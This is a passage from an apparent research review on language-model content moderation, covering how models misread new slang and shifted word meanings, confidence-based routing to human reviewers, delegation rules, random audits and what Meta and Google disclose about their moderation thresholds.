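This prediction is based on how the signals work, and it won't hold for every post. A hostile thread or a row of skull emojis can lower a model's confidence that a post is harmless. Researchers can measure how often that happens only if they record confidence as well as verdicts, and most studies of new language record only verdicts.

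### New words, new meanings and new rules

*NEO-BENCH* (2024), a benchmark of recent vocabulary, separates newly coined words from existing words that have gained a new meaning, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel cars. A coined word such as "maskhole", an insult from the Covid-19 pandemic, at least looks unusual, and a model can sometimes work out its meaning from its parts.

When an old word gains a new meaning, nothing in the word itself shows the change. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) presents a lexicon of 19 words that have become insults while keeping their ordinary senses, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". These words have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. Blocking them would remove harmless posts about weather and tools. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports that fixed word lists miss new slurs and flag harmless uses of listed words.

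A post that involves a new kind of harm or falls under a new rule may contain no words that are new to the model. If a platform extends its harassment policy to cover attacks on people for refusing a vaccine, the correct verdict on some posts changes immediately. The model may still classify those posts using the concept of harassment it learned in training, with the same confidence as before.

### Slang that reviewers don't know either

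In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, the children born from 2010 onwards. They asked four language models to explain each expression, describe how its meaning varies between platforms, and identify any safety concerns. They also tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

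| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Safety risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Professional moderators | 72.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

Mehta and Giunchiglia scored comprehension but did not record confidence, so the models may have been unsure about the expressions they misunderstood. The test was also easier than moderation in one respect, because the researchers told the models that the phrase was youth slang and asked for its risks. The children also had an advantage, because the researchers marked the models' answers against interpretations that Generation Alpha users had validated.

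The moderators' 38% matters most for routing. Even if a model lowered its confidence and the software escalated the post, a reviewer who didn't know the expression might well approve it. Unlike learning to defer, routing by confidence alone doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

The reference labels can also hide this problem. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) studies language that young people find toxic and adults do not, and warns that detectors trained on adults' labels easily overlook it. If adults also label the test set, a detector that confidently rates such language as harmless will be scored as correct.

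### Changed words and passing years

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair used a recently coined term or a new sense of a word, and the other expressed the same meaning in older vocabulary, so both should get the same verdict. Six models gave the two sentences different verdicts in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%.

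The researchers did not measure confidence here either. A model might have gone from 55% "hateful" to 55% "not hateful", which a review threshold would catch, or from 95% "hateful" to 5%, which it would miss. The changes went in both directions, so the figures include new wrong flags as well as new misses.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ran the models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations between words and hate, but most of GPT-4o's drop probably occurred because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. The scores of FLAN-T5-small, which never correctly flagged a hateful post, imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 30%. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of flags are wrong, which lowers F1 even if the model's error rates stay the same. At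 GPT-4o's 2017 error rates, this effect alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64. GPT-4o may also have seen much of the posts' vocabulary in training, since the posts predate its October 2023 training cutoff.

### Waves of hate and Korean political comments

Sudden events can bring new targets of hate and new insults at the same time. Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected tweets about the pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Four existing moderation tools caught only 15% to 31% of the hateful tweets.

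That is a very high miss rate, but the study reports verdicts without confidence scores. If a tool flags posts at 0.50 and above, a missed tweet could have scored 0.45 or 0.02. Routing by confidence would send the tweet at 0.45 to a reviewer and publish the one at 0.02, so the miss rate doesn't show how many of these tweets would have been published without review.

In *From Ground Trust to Truth*, Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025) gathered 9.28 million comments that readers posted on Korean political news in 2024. Classifiers trained on five older datasets, the latest from March 2022, labelled 62% of the comments as offensive. A vote among prompted language models labelled 83% as offensive, as did a method in which copies of one model argued both sides before a final decision.

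The gap may mean that the older classifiers missed new forms of abuse, or that the language models flagged too much. The main results don't show which, because the comments had no human labels. Yu and colleagues used the majority of the three methods as the reference, so the accuracies they report, 95.0% for the vote among language models and 81.1% for the older classifiers, depend only on how often the methods agreed with each other. The two language-model methods agreed on 85.8% of comments, and on those they formed the majority regardless of the classifiers' output. They also shared a model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The study did not measure confidence.

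### New definitions and unchanged confidence

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every verdict. The models judged 1,000 posts from each of five toxicity datasets. The researchers sometimes gave them the dataset's own definition of the offence and sometimes one from elsewhere. Substituting a definition imitates a platform whose prompt doesn't match its policy.

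| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Over-flagging (+) or under-flagging (−), in points | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, Fox News comments | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, Twitter | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

Substituting narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, made the models flag too little, and substituting broad ones made them flag too much. The models' confidence did not reflect the drop in accuracy. With the gaming definition, accuracy fell by 5.6 points while average confidence rose by 0.4.

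Casanova and colleagues point out that the models could not detect that the definition was wrong. A stated confidence of 90% can be reasonable as an estimate of whether a post breaks the rule in the prompt and still be no guide to whether it breaks the rule the platform intended. Routing would still work to some extent if confidence dropped on the posts whose verdicts changed, but the published averages don't show whether it did. The experiment changed the rules and not the vocabulary, so it is indirect evidence about slang.

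The researchers also asked each model what makes content toxic and measured how similar its explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62) after allowing for differences between datasets. This comparison could help a platform choose between models, but the interval is too wide for it to replace a test on labelled posts.

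Models are sometimes unsure about posts they misread. The errors with the lowest confidence were mostly short fragments of game chat, such as "noob" and "bot", whose meaning depends on a conversation the models couldn't see. A confidence threshold would send these to reviewers. Confidence can evidently fall when a post is too short to interpret without context, but a complete sentence with an ordinary meaning gives no sign that context is missing.

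### Supplying definitions and recent examples

One remedy is to tell the model what has changed, as Vishwamitra and colleagues do with their system HateGuard. Human moderators pick out a few tweets from a new wave of hate, 10 to 20 per quarter in the tests, and software extracts the new targets and insulting terms. The software then adds these to a series of questions for GPT-4: whether the tweet mentions a person or group, whether it contains derogatory language, whether that language is aimed at the target, and whether it incites hatred. Updating the prompt takes far less time than retraining a classifier, which matters because the use of anti-Asian hashtags peaked within the first three months of 2020.

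HateGuard was right on about 94% of the tweets and caught 92% to 94% of the hateful ones in each quarter. However, GPT-4 with a general prompt without the new terms already caught 80% to 96%, depending on the wave. HateGuard's larger gain was in avoiding wrong flags, as 92% to 96% of its flags were right, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4 with the general prompt. HateGuard added the step-by-step questions and the new terms together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. GPT-4 also came out in 2023, after all three events, and may have learned some of the terms in training.

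Yu and colleagues compared five single prompts on the Korean comments. Adding a definition of offensive language raised agreement with their majority labels from 89.5% to 92.2%, the best result for any single prompt. Adding a summary of the news article gave 89.9% agreement and the lowest F1 score of the five. More context therefore does not always improve results, although the labels were again a majority vote over the methods' own outputs.

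The most direct evidence about confident mistakes comes from Casanova and colleagues. They took verdicts that models got wrong when given only the name of the offence, then added definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. These changes corrected 34.8% of the errors overall, including 51.8% of those with a confidence between 60% and 70% but only 20.8% of those above 90%. The errors least likely to reach human reviewers are thus among the hardest to fix by prompting. Even three rounds of added examples, definitions and a request to reconsider corrected only 8.5% of the high-confidence errors.

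Prompting also reversed some correct verdicts, so adding the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

These results may understate how much a definition can help with slang. A general definition of toxicity adds little to what a model has already learned, but a glossary entry for "acoustic" gives it a slang meaning it doesn't know. Even if the entry didn't change the model's verdict, it could lower the model's confidence enough to send the post to a human reviewer. Neither Casanova's team nor Vishwamitra's measured that effect. A glossary could also cause new mistakes, such as sending posts about acoustic guitars to reviewers, so a platform would have to test it on harmless uses of the same word.

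### Detecting unfamiliar language

A glossary helps only after someone has noticed the new usage. Software can look for new usage by comparing posts with a dictionary or older posts. HateGuard extracts keywords from tweets moderators supply and checks them against WordNet, a lexical database. Starting from ten tweets, it found one new target and two new terms related to masks. The list grew to 39 targets and terms before that wave of online hate peaked.

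A dictionary check works for new words like "maskhole" but is much less useful for "snowflake", which dictionaries already list. Software can instead track whether people have started to use a word more often or alongside different words. Franzese and colleagues note that standard methods for detecting changes in meaning often assume that a new sense replaces the old one across the whole population. A hostile sense may spread in a few communities while everyone else keeps using the word as before, so the platform-wide average hardly changes. Tracking each community separately would make the change easier to see, but each measurement would rely on fewer posts.

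Neither study tested whether such a detector finds posts that a moderation model has confidently approved. A detector for unusual words would also flag product names, football chants and harmless jokes, and each false alarm takes up reviewers' time. The detector's value depends on how many missed violations reviewers find per hundred flagged posts, compared with a hundred posts chosen at random.

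### Random audits of approvals

A random audit doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on a list of suspicious words. The platform draws a random sample from the posts that the software approved with high confidence, and people judge them without seeing the model's verdict. If a share $q$ of the approvals are wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ posts contains at least one wrong approval is

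$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.005$ and $n = 600$, the chance is $1 - 0.995^{600} \approx 95\%$. In general, a 95% chance requires about $3/q$ posts.

| Share of approvals that are wrong | Posts needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Measuring how common wrong approvals are takes a larger sample than showing that they occur. At a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 600 would contain three wrong approvals on average. An audit that found exactly three would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

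The sample would also rarely pick up a particular new term early. If one in 50,000 approved posts contains a new slur, a random sample of 600 has only a 1.2% chance of including it. At that rate, a platform that approves ten million posts a day would still approve 200 containing the slur each day.

Combining the audit with a detector for surging words makes it more likely to find wrong approvals. Suppose 1% of approved posts contain a word whose use has recently surged, and these posts account for a fifth of all wrong approvals. At an overall error rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the posts with surging words would be wrong, so checking 30 of them would give a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The platform would still need the random sample, because the targeted sample would miss the other four-fifths of the errors.

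All of this assumes that the auditors recognise violations. Moderators in the slang study scored only 38% on safety risks. If auditors recognised the same share of wrong approvals, an audit of 600 posts would have a 68% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%, and reaching 95% would take nearly 1,600 posts. It may be cheaper to recruit auditors who know the language of the community they are checking, and for some communities those auditors would have to be young. Mehta and Giunchiglia found that many children avoid reporting worrying exchanges because they believe adults would misunderstand or play them down, so user complaints are no substitute for audits.

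Among these studies, a check of HateGuard comes closest to such an audit. Two experts labelled 1,500 randomly chosen tweets, including those the system had passed, and found that it had caught 99% of the hateful ones. But the researchers had collected the tweets by searching for hashtags linked to the three events, and 41% of the tweets in their labelled set were hateful. On ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer, auditors would have to read many more approved posts to find each miss. They can then search for the same expression in other posts to collect the 10 or 20 examples that a system like HateGuard needs.

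## Experiments with reviewers and with people who write delegation rules

Confidence routing uses the model's own score to decide which posts go to human reviewers, but that score can stay high on slang the model has never learned. In conditional delegation, people instead specify in advance the kinds of content on which the model may decide alone, and the software ignores the model's decisions on everything else.

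*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the idea with 240 crowdworkers. Each rule was a single keyword. If a participant made "stupid" a rule, the software would report a comment only if it contained that word and the model classified it as toxic.

### Writing the rules

The model was a version of BERT trained on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants wrote rules for 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data. The other half wrote rules for 22,000 Reddit comments, on which the model's F1 score was about 0.6, compared with about 0.8 on the Wikipedia comments.

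Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it, but they didn't see the correct labels. Each had to submit at least ten rules. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones. Lai and colleagues compared four versions of the task:

- **Keywords only.** There was no model, and a rule reported every comment containing the word. Reddit moderators can already do this with a tool called AutoModerator.
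- **Verdicts.** Participants saw whether the model judged each comment toxic.
- **Verdicts and highlights.** The interface also marked the words in each comment that the model had based its verdict on.
- **Verdicts, highlights and a word list.** Participants also saw the 15 words that the model relied on most often.

Adding the model can make a keyword rule more precise. Suppose 1,000 comments contain a swear word and 400 of them are toxic. A keyword rule reports all 1,000, so its precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic, is 40%. If the combined rule reports only the 350 comments that the model also flags, and 315 of those are toxic, its precision is 90%. It misses 85 toxic comments but leaves 565 harmless ones unreported. In the experiment, even "you" worked well as a keyword on Wikipedia, because the model could usually distinguish a personal attack from an ordinary form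 of address.

### Precision and coverage

The rules made the model more precise on both datasets, but they beat plain keywords only on the familiar one.

| Keyword rules combined with the model | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Precision compared with the model alone | Higher | Higher |
| Precision compared with keywords only | Higher | No clear gain; lower with the word list |
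| Toxic minus harmless comments reported, compared with keywords only | Higher | No clear gain; lower with the word list |

On Reddit, a person could outscore the model by reporting every comment that contained either of two slurs. This result may be specific to the dataset.

The combined rules are more precise than the model alone but have lower coverage. They can report only comments that the model already flags, so they can never catch more toxic comments than it does. Lai and colleagues consider catching every toxic comment a lower priority and measure coverage only through the balance of toxic and harmless reports. A high confidence threshold also raises precision and lowers coverage, and the researchers don't compare it with the combined rules at equal coverage. They did find that a threshold helped little on Reddit, where only 58% of the model's flags were right even when they required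 a toxicity score of 0.93.

Highlights and the word list did not improve the rules. Participants wrote rules faster with the list than with verdicts alone, but on Reddit the list also made their rules less precise as a set. Lai and colleagues suggest that it led participants to choose common but unreliable words, and they give one swear word as an example. That word can't explain the difference, because the same share of participants, 58.6%, chose it with the list as with verdicts alone. Other words on the list may be responsible.

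Participants didn't find the work very hard, rating its mental demand at 3.15 out of 5 on average and their negative emotions at 1.93. Their confidence in their own rules averaged 3.73 and did not differ significantly between the two datasets, although the model was much worse on Reddit. People who write delegation rules can therefore be overconfident too, so a platform would have to test the rules on labelled posts.

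The participants were not moderators, and each wrote only 10 to 12 rules in about ten minutes. Moderators who know their community might do better, especially if they could check their rules against past decisions.

### Rules compared with confidence thresholds

Conditional delegation and confidence routing make different mistakes on new content.

| | Confidence routing | Conditional delegation |
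|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary | A developer picks the threshold, and the model's score places each post | Moderators name the kinds of content |
| When | Post by post | Before the model is used, with later revisions by hand |
| A new insult that no rule mentions | The model decides if it is confident | The model may not decide |
| A listed word that gains a harmless meaning | The model decides if it is confident | The model still decides until someone changes the rule |

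The default determines what happens to a post that no rule covers. In the workflow that Lai and colleagues simulated, the software leaves such comments up. This prevents wrong removals, but harmful comments stay up too. Sending all such posts to reviewers would catch more harm, but ten keywords cover only a small part of what people write, and a large platform could not review the rest. A platform could instead use rules to limit what the model may remove, then use confidence scores and random audits to choose which of the remaining posts to send to reviewers. Lai and colleagues propose studying rules and output scores together but did not test a combination.

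Language models could make the rules more flexible. A moderator might write that the model can decide alone on spam but must send anything about self-harm to a human reviewer. Experiments have tested a related task, in which people write the content policy rather than the limits of the model's authority. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* compared three ways for users to build a filter: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and prompting a language model. In this 2024 experiment, prompting produced the best filters fastest, mainly because they caught more unwanted content. Precision levelled off or fell over time, as users kept adding categories instead of making their instructions more specific, which many found harder. The same habit would be a problem in delegation rules, which are meant to keep the model from deciding cases where it is unreliable.

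A written limit also works only if the model follows it. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, warn that a policy in a prompt cannot fully control a model's behaviour. Software can enforce a keyword rule exactly, by checking whether the word is there. But a language model that has to judge whether a post is "about self-harm" can be as confidently wrong about that as about the moderation verdict.

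### Telling reviewers that a model deferred

Under either design, people receive the posts the model doesn't decide, and what they are told about those posts can change their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this by asking 198 participants whether pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 pictures, all of which a model had deferred because its score fell in an uncertain range. The researchers picked the pictures so that the model's own guess was right on exactly half.

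Each participant saw 20 pictures in each of four conditions: no message about the model, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, and both the note and the prediction. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with the note alone. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure effort or time.

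Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Without the note, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it had got wrong. People were more likely to follow the model when they were unsure, and they tended to be unsure about the pictures it had got wrong. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on about 66% of the pictures the model had classified correctly and about 51% of the others.

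This overlap matters more for routing than the wording of the message does. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of the pictures that the researchers used to design the system. A simulation that used this accuracy for every picture would greatly overestimate what reviewers add, because the deferred pictures are the hard ones. The participants were different people from the volunteers, so some of the gap in accuracy may reflect experience.

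For moderation, the experiment suggests telling reviewers that a post was escalated but hiding the model's verdict until they have reached their own. Bondi and colleagues caution that the effects may not carry over to other datasets or to experts. Participants only had to decide whether a picture contained an animal, but a moderation reviewer may need to know which rule the model flagged the post for breaking.

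*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) summarises an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI system delegated items to them, whether or not they knew it had done so.

### When most escalated items have the same answer

A router can also affect reviewers through the mix of items it sends. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 pictures of galaxies, all passed to them by a deferral system, as smooth or not smooth. Depending on the participant, 10%, 50% or 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

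Participants were right on 75% of the pictures in the balanced set and on about 65% in the lopsided ones. The extra errors were on the more common type of galaxy. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the set was smooth, but only 62% when nearly all the set was smooth. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided sets, a change of answer was less often correct the longer such a run had lasted. This analysis was exploratory, and its result differs from research on airport screening, where people tend to miss the rare items.

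Moderation queues can also fill up with one class of post. The researchers simulated deferral on the tweets that Mozannar and Sontag used. They removed examples of the most common class from the training data but left it common in the test data. That class grew from 47% to 92% of the tweets deferred by a simple confidence threshold. The setup resembles a situation in which a platform suddenly receives many posts of a kind its model has rarely seen.

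If moderators react as the galaxy participants did, they would remove too many posts from a mostly harmless queue, because they would expect more violations than there are. Nobody in this experiment moderated posts, so the prediction is untested. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, which would cost a platform almost nothing to try.

### The gain from a reviewer who makes mistakes

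The simulations of routing gave reviewers perfect accuracy. To allow for mistakes, let $c$ again mean that the model is right and $r$ that the item goes to a reviewer, and let $h$ mean that the reviewer is right. System accuracy is then

$$P(\text{final decision right}) = P(c) + P(r)\,\bigl[P(h \mid r) - P(c \mid r)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the reviewer's accuracy minus the model's on the same reviewed items. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) treats this difference as the causal effect of deferring and shows how to estimate it when both verdicts are available for every deferred item.

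If people review 10% of posts and the model is right on 60% of those, a perfect reviewer raises overall accuracy by $0.10 \times (1.00 - 0.60) = 0.04$, or four percentage points. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time raises it by $0.10 \times (0.80 - 0.60) = 0.02$, half as much. The table breaks down the difference for 10,000 posts, of which people review 1,000, assuming that reviewers are equally accurate whether the model was right or wrong.

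| Reviewer's accuracy | Model errors corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Change in system accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 0 | +4 points |
| 90% | 360 | 60 | +3 points |
| 80% | 320 | 120 | +2 points |
| 70% | 280 | 180 | +1 point |
| 60% | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 300 | −1 point |

In the last row, review makes the system worse. The row above it resembles the results for tweets on which raters split 3–2. A typical rater and GPT-4o matched the majority equally often on those tweets.

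The same correction reduces the gain for Qwen2.5-32B on Hu's benchmark. If people who were right 80% of the time reviewed the fifth of cases in which the model was least confident, accuracy would rise from about 86% to about 90%, rather than the 94% possible with perfect reviewers.

Reviewer accuracy of 80% is plausible for hate speech. *HateBuffer* (2025) tests a tool that softens hateful comments to protect moderators' well-being. Participants who saw the original comments were right 79% of the time. However, the wildlife experiment suggests that accuracy would be lower on comments that a model had escalated, which these were not.

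### Korean comments escalated to people

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, tested escalation from a language model to human reviewers. They used 171 Korean comments that all required some knowledge of Korean culture. Three instances of GPT-4o judged each comment, using background notes that software had compiled from web searches. A unanimous verdict was final; otherwise, the comment went to three graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany, who saw the same notes and decided by majority vote.

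The whole system was right on 78% of the comments, compared with 71% for GPT-4o in a baseline test. Much of this gain didn't come from the reviewers. The three GPT-4o instances split on 28 comments, and the student reviewers decided 21 of them (75%) correctly. Park and colleagues compare this with 43% for GPT-4o, but that is the score of the worst instance. The three instances were right on 12, 16 and 17 of the split comments, for a total of 45 right votes. A split comment has two right votes if the majority is right and one if it is wrong, so the majority must have been right on 17 of the 28, four fewer than the students.

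| Who decides the 28 split comments | Right on those 28 | Right on all 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three GPT-4o instances | 17 (61%) | 129 (75.4%) |
| Majority of the three students | 21 (75%) | 133 (77.8%) |

The students therefore added four correct verdicts, or 2.3 percentage points, about what the calculation with an 80% reviewer predicts. The sample is so small that chance could easily explain the difference.

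Checking for disagreement among the instances also missed most of the errors. The GPT-4o instances were unanimous but wrong on 31 of the other 143 comments, so reviewers saw only 11 of the 42 comments that the majority got wrong, and better reviewers could not have corrected the other 31.

The background notes may have mattered more than the routing. In a separate test on 12 comments, three people who weren't Korean were right 22% of the time without notes and 61% with them. They judged the same comments twice, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity. GPT-4o also improved, from 67% to 92%. When a model is uncertain because it lacks context, providing that context may be more useful than sending the post to a reviewer who lacks it too.

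### Time and workload

Park and colleagues say their system reduced human workload by 83.6%, because people saw only 28 of the 171 comments. But three people judged each of those 28, making 84 judgements, which is about half the work of one person reading all 171.

Counting items also overstates the savings, because routing leaves people with the items that are slow to check. Bondi and colleagues expected their system to cut the pictures that people check each month from 109,000 to about 1,000, and the time from 302 hours to about 3. The 302 hours works out to ten seconds per picture, but they estimate that an easy picture takes one second. At one second per easy picture, people would need about 33 hours to check everything, so the system would remove 99% of the pictures but only about 91% of the checking time.

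Difficult moderation decisions also take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that people took longest to choose between two posts with about equally offensive language, and were fastest when one post contained a slur and the other had much milder language.

Estimates of reviewing capacity often start from the speed of review in ordinary queues. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* assumes that a moderator reviews 100 tweets per hour, based on reports that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day. At that rate, one person would need 10 hours to review the 1,000 posts in the earlier calculation, and a reviewer with 80% accuracy would make 200 more correct decisions than the model alone. If escalated posts took twice as long to review, each additional correct decision would take six minutes instead of three.

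### More than one reviewer

The same simulation assigns three reviewers to each tweet because people agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Using this majority vote in the earlier calculation would raise the gain from two points to about three, but take 30 hours instead of 10. A platform could get the same decisions in about 23 hours by using a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which would happen on 32% of posts. Real reviewers would gain less from voting, because people who don't know a slang term will tend to make the same mistake.

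Volunteer moderators also disagree on everyday cases. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which Reddit moderators judged the same comments and disagreed on 13% and 23% of them. The paper's own system is designed to find such cases before one moderator settles them alone. It learns from a community's moderation log how each moderator tends to decide, then recommends a panel vote if it predicts a disagreement. Confidence routing instead relies on a model's estimate of whether its own verdict is right.

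Koshy and colleagues simulated the system on two datasets. On a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set of comments, which crowdworkers judged against a rule from the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, the same result required sending 60% of the cases. The system did better than choosing cases at random on both datasets, but sending 60% to a panel would save a busy team much less work than sending a third.

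## What platforms disclose about confidence thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it automates some moderation decisions only when its models are confident. It does not say publicly how confident the models have to be, or how often they are wrong when they are confident. Engineers at Meta, Google and Tencent have published more detailed accounts of their production systems, but these mostly report how much work the software saves or how much harmful content it finds.

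### Meta's statements about confidence

Meta (2022) describes enforcement technology in which a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. A new model may have low confidence at first, so people make the final decision and the model learns from what they decide.

Meta (2024) says three factors determine which posts people review first: how much harm a post could do, how quickly it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Among equally harmful and viral posts, reviewers therefore see the most likely violations first, rather than the posts the model is least certain about. In simulations by Kivlichan and colleagues, ordering posts by uncertainty worked better when reviewers had little time.

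In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Four months later, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had raised the removal thresholds of its automated systems and added layers of review before some removals. It also said it had begun using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule.

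Meta published neither threshold. It also didn't explain whether "highly confident" refers to a token probability, a confidence level written in the model's output, or some other score. It gave no error rate for the posts the models cleared.

Posts in a review queue differ from ordinary posts because a user or another model has often flagged them already. Suppose that 2% of ordinary posts break the rules but 20% of queued posts do. The earlier formula for adjusting to how common harm is would then convert a score of 0.01, calibrated on ordinary posts, to a probability of about 0.11 in the queue. That is above the 0.05 limit for keeping a post in the earlier example, so clearing the post would be a mistake. Meta may have calibrated its models on queued posts, but it hasn't said so.

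### Ordering Meta's review queue

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta combined scores from many models to choose what people review. These were older classifiers and handwritten rules, not large language models. Software removed the clearest violations automatically, and the scores determined which of the other flagged posts went to reviewers, who handled over two million items a day in late 2021.

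Scores from different models aren't directly comparable. A 0.6 from a nudity model may indicate a worse violation than a 0.9 from a hate speech model. The system therefore divides each model's scores into ranges and learns a multiplier for each range from reviewers' rulings. If $x_i$ is the score from model $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the multiplier for the range it falls in, the predicted severity of the post is

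$$\hat{y} = \max_i \,\beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\sum x_i\, y}{\sum x_i^2}$$

The sums run over reviewed posts whose scores fell in the same range, and $y$ is the severity the reviewer found, with 0 for a harmless post. If the multiplier is 2 for the hate speech score of 0.9 and 5 for the nudity score of 0.6, the predicted severities are 1.8 and 3.0, so the post with the lower raw score is reviewed first. Avadhanula and colleagues call this calibration, but it estimates severity on a common scale, not the probability that a verdict is right.

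Like the learning version of BACID, the system gets a post's true severity only if someone reviews it, and it uses optimism to get rulings on kinds of posts that people have rarely reviewed. Its bandit algorithm, which learns by trying out options, adds a margin to each multiplier. The margin is larger when reviewers have judged few posts in that multiplier's range. Suppose a new model has an estimated multiplier of 3 and a margin of 4. A post that it scores at 0.5 then gets $0.5 \times (3 + 4) = 3.5$ and goes ahead of both earlier posts. If reviewers keep finding such posts harmless, the multiplier and the margin shrink.

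After the 2021 European football championship final, people used otherwise harmless emojis in racist comments about Black players. Meta's engineers quickly wrote a rule that looked for those emojis in posts about football, and an algorithm learned from reviewers' rulings how much weight to give the rule. The algorithm updates its estimates every five minutes and gives recent rulings more weight than old ones.

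The order of review also depends on how many people will see a post. Meta calculates the value of removing it as

$$(\text{predicted future views} + \text{constant}) \times \text{severity}$$

and gives priority to posts for which this value is changing fastest. In a 12-day test in August 2021, the new system raised the total value of reviewed content by 13% over Meta's previous system, with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could have been very small. The measure also leaves out violations that reviewers never saw.

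A later system at Meta corrects scores that are accurate on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.90 and 900 of them are violations, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. If 846 of the 900 English posts are violations but only 54 of the 100 posts in another language are, the score is far too high for the second language. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds such groups without anyone listing them in advance. The method trains decision trees to correct the original score, using that score and facts such as the user's country, and repeats the process until the results on held-out data stop improving.

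Hundreds of Meta's production models use the method. It lowered expected calibration error for 86.0% of the more than 120 models in one comparison, and it significantly outperformed Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models in live tests. These counts cover Meta's models in general, not only those for moderation, and they don't measure how much error remained. A moderation team using the method would need labels for posts at every score. If it had labels only for reviewed posts, the method could correct the scores for those posts and still leave the automated verdicts badly calibrated.

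### Automation at Google Ads and Tencent

Google Ads has used a language model without relying on the model's confidence. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for finding sexual content in image ads. Running a language model on every image would have taken too much computing power, so the software first selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or scored highly on older models. It then removed duplicates and took a varied sample. These steps cut 400 million images from a 30-day period to about 400,000.

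The language model answered yes or no for each image it reviewed, and the software copied that answer to near-identical images. Qiao and colleagues don't give the thresholds used for the older models' scores or for similarity between images. They also don't describe a confidence score for the language model's answers or a step that sends uncertain images to people. They report that the pipeline labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy. They don't give the precision figure.

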